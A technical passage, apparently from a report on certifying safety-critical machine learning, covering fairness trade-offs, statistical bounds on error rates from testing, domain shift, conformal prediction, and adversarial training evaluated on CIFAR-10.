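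A doctor uses the output of a diagnostic tool to decide what to do next, so the output needs to mean the same thing for every group. This makes calibration and PPV important. If a score of 30% meant a 20% risk for women and a 40% risk for men, doctors would have good reason to treat the same score differently for each. The miss rate also matters, since it determines who goes untreated. A hospital that keeps PPV and the miss rate equal across groups has to accept different false-alarm rates whenever the disease is more common in one group. That difference is easier to defend if a false alarm leads to a blood test than if it leads to surgery.

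With automatic braking, nobody interprets the score before the car acts, so equal miss rates matter most. The theorems do not rule these out for children and adults, because an image of an empty road belongs to neither group. Neither group therefore has its own false-alarm rate or base rate, and equal miss rates do not conflict with the identity. The conflict returns when the strata are parts of the operating domain, such as towns and motorways. Pedestrians are in the car's path more often in towns, so a detector with the same PPV and miss rate in both has more false alarms per empty image in towns.

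Demographic parity, which Chouldechova calls statistical parity, requires the same alarm rate in every group. This can make sense in hiring. In the medical example, the tool would have to flag the same share of both groups even though illness is three times as common in one of them. Demographic parity also does not limit how many ill patients the tool misses.

### Bias, variance and noise

Once the developers have chosen an error rate to compare, they need to know why it differs between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts. The split is based on all the functions that developers would get if they repeated the same training many times, each time with a fresh training set of the same size.

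Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible function of the available inputs, as with a distant pedestrian who covers too few pixels to be recognisable. Bias is the error from cases in which the majority vote of all the trained functions differs from the best possible answer. Variance is the error from individual functions that deviate from the majority vote because of the particular examples they happened to receive. For groups 0 and 1, the gap in error is

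$$\Gamma = \big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

The same split applies to the overall error rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. For yes-or-no answers, variance reduces the error wherever the majority vote is wrong, because a function that disagrees with a wrong answer is right.

Each part has its own remedy:

| Part | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few examples of the group, or a very varied group | More examples |
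| Noise | The inputs lack the information needed | Better features, such as a thermal camera |
| Bias | The type of model cannot fit both groups well | A more flexible model; neither examples nor features address the cause |

Developers can train on subsets of increasing size to estimate how much more data would help. Chen and colleagues assume that the error on a group with $n$ examples follows $\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the bias and noise that remain with unlimited data. In census data on income, the difference in miss rate between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but according to the fitted curves, a difference of about four percentage points would remain however many people were added. Such an estimate of $\delta$ is uncertain, because most of the error at realistic sample sizes comes from the term that shrinks with $n$.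 Variance is easier to estimate, by resampling the data, but bias and noise are difficult to separate for inputs as complex as images.

If the noise differs between two groups, a function can have equal error rates only with additional information or more bias or variance. Many fairness methods equalise the rates by adding avoidable errors to one group until they offset the unavoidable errors of the other. A better way to equalise miss rates is to lower the braking threshold at night. This also counts as bias, because it adds more false alarms than it removes misses and so raises the total number of errors, but the car hits fewer people.

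Better features can improve accuracy and fairness together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, simulated the assessment of homes for US property tax, where owners of cheaper homes tend to pay too much. When they added property characteristics to the models, gains in accuracy and in fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Tax assessors often work with sparse data, which left much room for improvement. Smith and colleagues note that, in theory, a trade-off between accuracy and fairness becomes inevitable when nobody can make the function more accurate for the worst-off group. Designers of a well-funded detector may get closer to that point than a county tax office can.

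### Dividing a fixed collection budget

Collecting and labelling examples costs money, so more images of one group usually mean fewer of another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the effect with a formula for the error in group $g$:

$$E_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ is the total number, and $p$ is now an exponent, not a base rate. The $\sigma_g$ term covers what the function can learn only from the group's own data, and the $\tau_g$ term covers what it can learn from all the data. For example, a linear function might have the same slopes for all groups but a separate constant for each. All the data then help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data help to estimate its constant. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that no amount of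 data removes.

If group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of actual use, the division of a fixed budget that gives the lowest average error is

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

The exponent $1/(p+1)$ is less than one, so it brings the shares closer together. When all groups are equally hard to learn, the best training set therefore over-represents small groups, even if the developers care only about the average. With $p = 0.5$, night encounters that make up 10% of actual use should make up about 19% of the training set. Additional images of the same group have diminishing returns, so the thousandth night image improves the function more than the nine-thousandth day image.

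The effect is larger if night images are also harder. Suppose that $p = 0.5$, $\sigma^2$ is 1 by day and 4 at night, the other terms are zero, and the budget is 10,000 images.

| Night images | Error by day | Error at night | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (same share as in use) | 1.1% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| 3,680 (lowest average) | 1.3% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 5,000 (half) | 1.4% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
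| 9,410 (lowest worst-group error) | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Moving from 1,000 to 3,680 night images lowers both the average and the worst-group error, so a training set that is representative of actual use is a poor choice here. Going on to 5,000 barely raises the average error. The developers face a serious trade-off only beyond that point. It becomes severe in the last step, which lowers the night-time error by 1.6 percentage points but more than doubles the average error.

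Developers who cannot collect new data can give the existing night images more weight in training. This corrects the average in principle, but if there are few night images, the result depends heavily on which ones they have. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most when one group was very small, and that a well-composed training set was more reliable.

The formula is less dependable for planning than its optimum suggests. The derivation assumes the same exponents for every group, but the fitted exponents often differed. They were about 0.5 for small photographs, whereas the group-specific exponent was below 0.1 for several other datasets. At values that low, the optimal shares are close to those in actual use. The formula also ignores that some groups are more alike than others. For example, images of dusk may help at night when images of noon do not.

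Rolf and colleagues tested whether a pilot sample could guide later data collection. They fitted the formula to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and chose the split between genres that minimised the predicted worst-group error. On average, this split gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But for a new set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of history books ranged from 0.02% to 4% across pilot samples. For a safety-critical system, a pilot is useful for finding which group needs more data, but developers should then measure the improvement instead of relying on the formula's prediction.

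### Equal errors, lowest worst error and minimum standards

The same choice arises in training. An equality constraint limits the difference in error between groups, for instance $|E_a-E_b|\le 0.01$, and keeps as much accuracy as possible. Worst-group minimisation instead looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ E_g(\theta)$$

If a function already misses 10% of children, missing more adults does not improve its score under this objective. Missing more adults does help satisfy an equality constraint, which is how levelling down happens.

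Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down when making results worse for one group does not improve them for another. They argue that it causes arbitrary harm in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself. In cancer screening, for example, someone's tumour goes undetected so that the groups' results match. They also argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, undermines solidarity between groups and can stigmatise the group it is meant to help. In their view, it wastes the chance to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is the purpose of equality law, and conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including those based on priority for the worst off and those based on everyone having enough.

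Their explanation is that developers measure fairness only as a difference, so their methods can correct only that difference. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) reaches a related conclusion about image classifiers. Its full title refers to "Pareto inefficiencies", meaning that some groups could do better without any other group doing worse.

There are reasonable arguments for equality constraints. When a resource is scarce, taking from one group can be the only way to help another. If a health service can screen only 5% of the population, every place it gives to an under-served group comes from someone else, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. Equality requirements can also push suppliers to improve their products. A manufacturer that may not sell a detector with unequal miss rates has a reason to pay for more images of children, while one that only has to meet a minimum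 can stop once it does. Some philosophers also hold that equality has value in itself, alongside welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues take such arguments seriously but conclude that developers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice.

The argument that a fairness requirement puts pressure on the manufacturer works only if the manufacturer cannot meet the requirement by making the better results worse. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each group's miss rate with that of the unconstrained function and rejecting any increase that does not reduce misses in another group. Missing more adults is unlikely to protect any child, so for hazard detection the argument supports measuring and investigating the gap between groups more than forcing it to zero.

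Minimising the worst group's error has two drawbacks. If that error is mostly noise, the objective cannot be improved further, and it does not penalise increases in the other groups' errors up to the same level. The method can also cause more misses than it prevents. In the table of training budgets, increasing the number of night images from 5,000 to 9,410 would prevent about 15 misses at night but add about 240 by day over 10,000 encounters in actual use.

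Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require that every group's error not exceed a stated limit, $E_g \le c$. Developers can pursue overall accuracy within these limits. This avoids both problems if $c$ is achievable. The difficulty is then choosing $c$, since a lax limit could permit a detector that misses 5% of children and 0.5% of adults.

### Fairness under attack

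Equalising error rates may also make a function easier to attack. Tran, Zhu and colleagues explain this in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) by an input's distance to the decision boundary, which is how much the input can be altered before the answer changes. If equalising error rates moves the boundary towards a region with many inputs, small alterations will change more answers.

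The proof by Tran and colleagues uses a very simple task in which each input is a single number, both classes are equally common, and the function classifies inputs above a threshold as positive. The negative class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the positive class has a higher mean and a larger standard deviation $K$. The protected groups are the two classes, so "fair" means that the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. They prove that, if attacks are small relative to the distance between the means and $K$ is below a certain bound, the most accurate threshold lies above the fair one and below the most robust one. The fair threshold also has the smallest average distance to the inputs.

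With means of 0 and 4, $K = 2$ and an attack that can shift each input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Misses under attack | False alarms under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Highest accuracy | 1.66 | 12.1% | 4.8% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Highest robust accuracy | 1.92 | 14.9% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 7.8% |

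The average error of the two classes under attack is 17.1% at the fair threshold and 14.6% at the most robust one, as the theorem predicts. But if the positive class consists of hazards, the fair threshold misses the fewest of them under attack. The theorem weights misses and false alarms equally, although they are rarely equally bad in a safety-critical system. If the harmless inputs were the more varied class, the fair threshold would miss more hazards instead.

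The proof has little bearing on fairness between children and adults, because a brake's miss rate need not equal its false-alarm rate. Tran and colleagues offer more general support from deep networks trained on face photographs and other images. Stronger fairness penalties reduced the estimated distance to the boundary and increased boundary errors by up to 9%. The researchers were able to reduce the conflict by capping the loss on each example, so that a few badly misclassified inputs far from the boundary no longer pulled it towards the rest.

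Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, train a model for both robustness and fairness. They use adversarial training but limit the squared difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities to a budget $\tau$. The model predicts whether a person's income is above $50,000, using census records from 45,222 people, and the two groups are men and women. The attacks can change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours.

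Adversarial training alone prevented most of the widening under attack of the gap in positive predictions, but left the original gap of about 19 percentage points nearly unchanged. With $\tau = 0.015$, the gap under attack fell by about half. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell by 3 to 5 points, though the functions still did better under attack than ordinarily trained ones. The share of correct answers that the attacks overturned fell slightly, from 2.4% to 1.9% for the linear model and from 3.3% to 3.0% for a small network. The lost accuracy therefore came from mistakes made without an attack, and the mechanism that Tran and colleagues describe is not visible in these results. However, the two studies do not contradict each other, because they equalise different things.

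A theorem in the same paper raises a more serious safety concern, because it shows that demographic parity places no limit on the difference in miss rates between groups. Suppose half of each group are real cases. A function could flag only the real cases in one group and only the other people in the second. It would satisfy parity perfectly because it flags half of each group, but it would miss no cases in the first group and every case in the second.

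The experiment showed a milder version of this effect. Before the constraint, the linear model recognised high earners more often among men than among women. With $\tau = 0.015$, the rate fell by 15.8 percentage points for men and rose by 4.5 for women, so on average it became higher for women. Much of the apparent gain in fairness therefore came from lowering the rate for men, which is known as levelling down. The exact point of reversal varied between the three repetitions.

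Rivas and Frank did not test a fairness constraint without adversarial training, so their results cannot show how much of the drop in performance comes from combining the two. The attacks in training were also weaker than their nominal size, because ten steps of 0.01 can change a field by at most 0.1, while the final tests allowed 0.3. Their fairness constraint limits the gap between groups' average probabilities, and a function can satisfy it while the gap in its yes-or-no answers is larger.

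## Statistics: how much test data a safety claim needs

The calculations so far have assumed that error rates are known. In practice, developers only have test results, and a detector that missed nobody in 1,000 trials may still miss somebody in the next 1,000. Developers can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from those results. The limit depends mainly on the number of independent trials, and demonstrating the low error rates required in aviation would take more trials than developers can run.

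### Tests without a failure

If a function fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Once this probability is 5% or less, a tester who has seen no failure can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

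The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After $n$ operations without it, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

To support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 inputs, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is expensive but possible. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

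The 95% means that a function with a failure rate of $p$ or more would fail this test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a function that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the function was to be good enough before the test. The test also rejects many good functions. A function with a true failure rate of $p/3$ averages one failure in $3/p$ trials, so it passes only 37% of the time. To allow one failure, testers need about $4.7/p$ trials.

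### Rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test conventional flight software. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They assume that the chance of failure per input is constant and that inputs are independent, and they note that one failure is too few for a good estimate.

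They found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 1.3 years. This exception does not cover a camera that delivers many images per second. Testers also have to check whether each answer was correct, which for a learned function usually means paying people to label the images.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the observer's beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about a program and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure should give it this chance of running for another $t$ hours:

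$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For even odds of running a billion hours without failure, it would need to have already run a billion without failure. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, a particular prior distribution to represent ignorance of that rate, and tests that match actual use.

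Developers usually fix the faults that testing reveals, but the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total test time rose by a factor of almost 12. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule this out. The problem is probably worse for a learned function, because retraining can change its answers on inputs that it used to classify correctly.

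The most widely cited figures for cars come from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the $3/p$ rule turns this into 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other claims cost more:

| Claim about deaths, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
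|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 500 years |

Kalra and Paddock assume that every mile carries the same, independent risk, although manufacturers keep changing their cars during testing. They also treat the human death rate as known exactly. For injuries, which are far more common than deaths, the failure-free test takes only 3.9 million miles. Road tests can therefore support claims about frequent, milder harm long before they can support claims about deaths.

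### Tests with failures

Most tests of learned functions produce some errors. Suppose that a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians, an observed miss rate of 2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound on the true rate, with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$p\ \le\ \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} = 0.02+\sqrt{\frac{3.0}{2000}}\approx 5.9\%$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound is more precise. It is the value of $p$ at which a result this good or better would have exactly a 5% chance:

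$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With $k=20$ and $n=1000$, the solution is about 2.9%. With $k=0$, the equation reduces to the failure-free test.

Hoeffding's bound is looser because it holds for any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, including those that vary a lot. Rare errors vary little, and the Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for this. To support an error rate below 1 in 10,000 after a test without failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires 150 million trials, while Clopper-Pearson requires 30,000. If a regulator uses a bound as a pass mark, the choice of bound therefore strongly affects how much testing is needed.

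### A sample for every stratum

A low bound on the overall miss rate allows a much higher miss rate in a small stratum. If a detector misses nobody in 10,000 encounters, its overall miss rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If 100 of those encounters involved children at night, the bound for that stratum is 3%. Using the other 9,900 encounters to lower that bound would require an assumption about how similar the strata are.

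The hypothetical detector from the first section missed 10 of 100 children at night. These data are compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 16%, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound.

The amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of strata. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 failure-free encounters, so the 400 combinations of light, weather, distance and pedestrian from the first section would take 120,000. Each claim would still have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to 20 wrong claims among the 400 would be unsurprising. Testers who want 95% confidence in all the claims at once can divide the 5% by 400, which raises the requirement to about 900 encounters per combination, or 360,000 in total. Setting stricter limits only where an error would do the most harm would require less data. The National Academies want public datasets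 that divide the task into scenarios and give the severity of possible harm for each, which would help testers set these limits.

Comparing error rates between two groups takes more test data than setting a limit on either rate. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a test needs about 356 independent trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate. By the same kind of calculation, detecting the difference between a miss rate of 1% for adults and 1.5% for children takes nearly 8,000 encounters with each group. A test that finds no significant difference between groups may therefore have been too small to detect one.

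### Video frames and other repeated trials

Counting video frames as independent trials makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 300 frames of a pedestrian who is visible for ten seconds. If the detector misses her in one frame because her coat matches the wall, it will probably miss her in the next.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an approximate correction for $N$ measurements in groups of average size $\bar m$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a group:

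$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(\bar m-1)\rho}$$

In its example, 600 measurements in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group, carry as much information as about 48 independent measurements. With the same correlation, 300 frames of each of 100 pedestrians, or 30,000 frames in total, are equivalent to about 166 independent frames. If the test shows no failures, accounting for this correlation raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.01% to 1.8%.

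Nearby frames are usually more alike than distant ones. If neighbouring frames have correlation $r$, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame of separation, the usual approximation for the effective sample size of $N$ frames is $N(1-r)/(1+r)$. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this formula to compare weakly and strongly correlated data at the same effective size. An effective size of 2,000 requires 3,000 data points at $r=0.2$ and 18,000 at $r=0.8$. For video, $r$ could easily be 0.99, which would reduce 30,000 frames to an effective size of about 150.

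Nobody knows these correlations precisely, so *Model validation in machine learning* recommends using the number of independent units as the main measure of sample size. Here that number is 100 pedestrians, which gives a bound of 3%. Even separate encounters may be correlated if they involve the same street, the same camera or the same sunny week.

The independence of test results is always an assumption. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considers it reasonable when a system rarely has to act and returns to the same state between actions. This is true of a reactor's emergency shutdown system but not of a detector that watches a road continuously. For assessors who doubt the assumption, Salako derives cautious bounds that allow for correlated results.

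### Bounds computed from the training data

Developers would prefer not to reserve thousands of labelled examples for a test, and some theorems bound the error on new inputs using the training data alone. Because training picked the function for doing well on those examples, its successes on them are not independent trials, and the theorems have to account for this.

The classical solution is a bound that holds for every function the training could have picked. If there are $M$ of them, Hoeffding's inequality becomes

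$$E(f)\ \le\ \hat E(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat E$ is the error on the training data and $E$ the error on new inputs from the same source. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can take $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln M$ is about 22 million. With 60,000 training images, the square root is about 13.6. The theorem then guarantees an error rate below 1,360%, which is true of every function. Bounds like this are called vacuous.

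The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a better measure of the size of a class of functions. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The bound has the same form, with an extra term of roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. This bound is useful for simple functions with far more examples than parameters. In large networks, $d$ typically exceeds $n$, and refining the constants does not help. Such networks can fit even random labels perfectly, and a function that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on new inputs. A bound that depends only on the class and the training error must also hold in that case.

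PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct") take into account which function the training found. Before looking at the data, the developers choose a probability distribution $P$ over functions. Training produces another distribution $Q$, for example the trained parameters with some random noise added. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{kl}\big(\hat E(Q)\,\|\,E(Q)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}$$

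The left side measures the gap between the training error and the true error, and KL measures how far training moved from $P$ to $Q$. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If many parameter settings near the trained one work equally well, the developers can add a lot of noise to the parameters without increasing the training error, which keeps KL small. The bound can then be usable even for a network with far more parameters than examples.

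In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a PAC-Bayes bound of about 16% on the error of a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes. Its error on test images was about 3%. A Clopper-Pearson bound from 10,000 test images with that error rate would be below 4%. Developers can tighten a PAC-Bayes bound by choosing the prior $P$ with one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest, but the rest then serves much the same purpose as a test set.

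For a safety claim, testing on held-out data is better than relying on a PAC-Bayes guarantee, unless examples are extremely scarce. The PAC-Bayes guarantee also applies to the average over noisy versions of the learned function, whereas a car runs one fixed function. Engineers in EASA's MLEAP project also computed generalisation bounds during their certification trials.

### A shift that old test data cannot measure

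All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same source as the data, so they no longer apply if, for example, a car later drives somewhere else. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit scheme of the Austrian certification company TÜV Austria that builds on this assumption. The scheme requires a precise statistical definition of the domain and a test on independent samples from it.

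Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) describe what is missing in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a function $f$ with two possible answers,

$$E_{\text{new}}(f)\ \le\ E_{\text{old}}(f)+D+\lambda$$

$D$ measures how much the old and new inputs differ. Any two functions from the class disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and $D$ is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of functions. $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two distributions that any single function in the class can achieve.

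The proof compares $f$ with this best joint function $f^*$. On new inputs, $f$ is wrong only if $f^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher on new inputs than on old ones, and on old inputs they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and $D$ gives the bound.

Developers can estimate only $E_{\text{old}}$ from test data drawn from the old distribution. If a manufacturer films ten times as many encounters in southern Spain, that estimate becomes more precise, but $D$ and $\lambda$ for a Norwegian winter stay the same. Developers can estimate $D$ from unlabelled Norwegian images. To estimate $\lambda$ they need Norwegian labels, and with enough of those they could measure the miss rate directly.

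The theorem is more useful as a warning than as a calculation. A large network can easily tell snow from dry ground, so $D$ may be close to 1 even if the detector works well in both. Developers can predict performance better when they know what kind of shift to expect. In the day-and-night example, the rate within each stratum stayed the same and only the strata's shares changed, so the new average could be calculated from the old results. The National Academies expect the distribution to change in any real application and call for new theory organised by scenario.

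### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statement of uncertainty to each output without requiring any knowledge of how the function works. Instead of one label, it produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The National Academies illustrate it with three photographs of squirrels, each with a set that includes the correct species. The method has four steps:

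1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the function did, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

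With 999 examples and $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the old ones. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being in one of the first 990, in which case the set contains the correct label. This argument works for any function, but a bad function produces sets too large to be useful.

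The 99% is an average over all inputs, so when hazards are rare, a detector that never reports anyone can satisfy the guarantee. Developers can prevent this by calibrating only on images with people, so that the guarantee limits the average miss rate to 1%. Coverage can still be much lower in some conditions. If a tenth of the encounters happen at night, 99.9% coverage by day and 90.9% at night average 99%.

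Calibrating each stratum separately solves this for the strata the developers thought of, but each stratum then needs its own examples. With fewer than $1/\alpha-1$ examples, the prediction set has to include every label and the car brakes all the time. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, each stratum therefore needs at least 9,999 examples. This is fewer than the 30,000 from the failure-free test because the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 examples and a target error rate of 1%, roughly one calibration set in twenty leads to a true error rate above 1.6%.

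The argument about positions fails when the inputs shift. In fog, the function may give lower probabilities to the correct labels, so their scores rise above a threshold that the developers set in clear weather. If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can reweight the calibration examples. They can also recalibrate during operation where the correct answer soon becomes known. As the National Academies point out, a car that predicts where a cyclist will go can check its prediction a few seconds later. This kind of check doesn't show whether the car overlooked someone completely.

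### Ways to reduce the number of trials

Better test design helps a little. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares two robot control programs and stops as soon as the result is clear, which saved up to 32% of the trials. Testing two versions of a detector on the same images can also make the comparison more efficient. But the amount of testing would have to fall by a factor of many thousands to make a billion-hour requirement practical.

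Prior evidence can achieve more. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let assessors state a limited belief, such as 90% confidence before road testing that a car's failure rate is below some very low target $\varepsilon$. Their method then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs compatible with this statement. If $\theta$ is the prior confidence and no failure occurs, their theorem implies that reaching a confidence of $c$ in a rate below $p$ takes about

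$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

miles. With the human death rate as $p$, a target one hundred times lower and $c=95\%$, the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

As the last row shows, an assessor who is confident enough beforehand does not need a test at all. The difficulty is then to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple safety subsystem that does not rely on machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Another source of confidence is the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for an assessor who knows only that all $n$ earlier projects succeeded, and who should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes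 give 92%, but only if the new product is similar to the earlier ones and those really met the target, which is hard to establish.

Simulation provides trials cheaply. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated miles are drawn from a different distribution than road miles, so $D$ and $\lambda$ apply to them too. If the simulated pedestrians are slightly easier to see than real ones, a billion encounters will give a very precise estimate of the failure rate in simulation, which will differ from the rate on the road.

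Importance sampling concentrates the trials on conditions where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a situation in actual use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{failure on } x_i]$$

Suppose that a detector fails once in a million encounters, and that every failure involves children in snow, who make up one encounter in 100,000. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% from ordinary driving would take about 96 million encounters. If the testers stage only encounters with children in snow, the detector fails in a tenth of the trials, and fewer than 1,000 trials are enough. To calculate the overall rate from these trials, the testers must know how common children in snow are and which conditions cause failures. If children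 in snow are twice as common as the testers believe, the true rate is twice their estimate. If the detector also fails in low sun and the testers never include it, the estimate omits those failures, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission.

Redundancy divides the requirement between components. If a camera and a radar each miss one hazard in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100 million. Testers could support each rate separately with 30,000 trials. Butler and Finelli call the independence assumption problematic for software. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input difficult for one version tends to be difficult for the others.

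Two networks trained on the same images are likely to have the same gaps. A camera and a radar are more likely to fail independently, since darkness affects only the camera. But if both miss the same hazard once in a million cases, their combined failure rate is a hundred times the calculated rate, and ruling that out would take about three million trials of both sensors together.

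## Experiments on training data and resistance to adversarial inputs

Researchers could not determine from theory how much accuracy a function must lose to resist adversarial inputs, or how much of that loss more data would recover. They have run most of the experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They train on 50,000 photographs and test on the other 10,000. In the usual test, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. Between 2018 and 2024, the robust accuracy of leading networks under this limit rose from 44% to 74%, and their accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) also rose.

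### Adversarial training as a loop

Adversarial training, introduced in the section on theory, alternates between finding the worst allowed alterations of a batch of training images and training the network on them. The search has to start afresh for every batch because the network has changed and different alterations now cause it to make errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search only approximates the worst alteration, so a network that withstands every alteration used in training may still fail against one found by a better search.

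### Why weak attacks overstate robust accuracy

The same problem affects testing, so robust accuracy measured by attacks is only an upper limit on the true value. Some defences merely hide the direction in which the loss rises, so a search that relies on this direction gets stuck and misses harmful alterations.

RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy, tests every network with AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four. In the ranking of late 2020, four published defences scored below 2%. Capable teams evaluating in good faith also somewhat overestimated robust accuracy. One network's robust accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.9% when testers restarted the search for adversarial inputs 1,000 times, although they did this for only a tenth of the test images.

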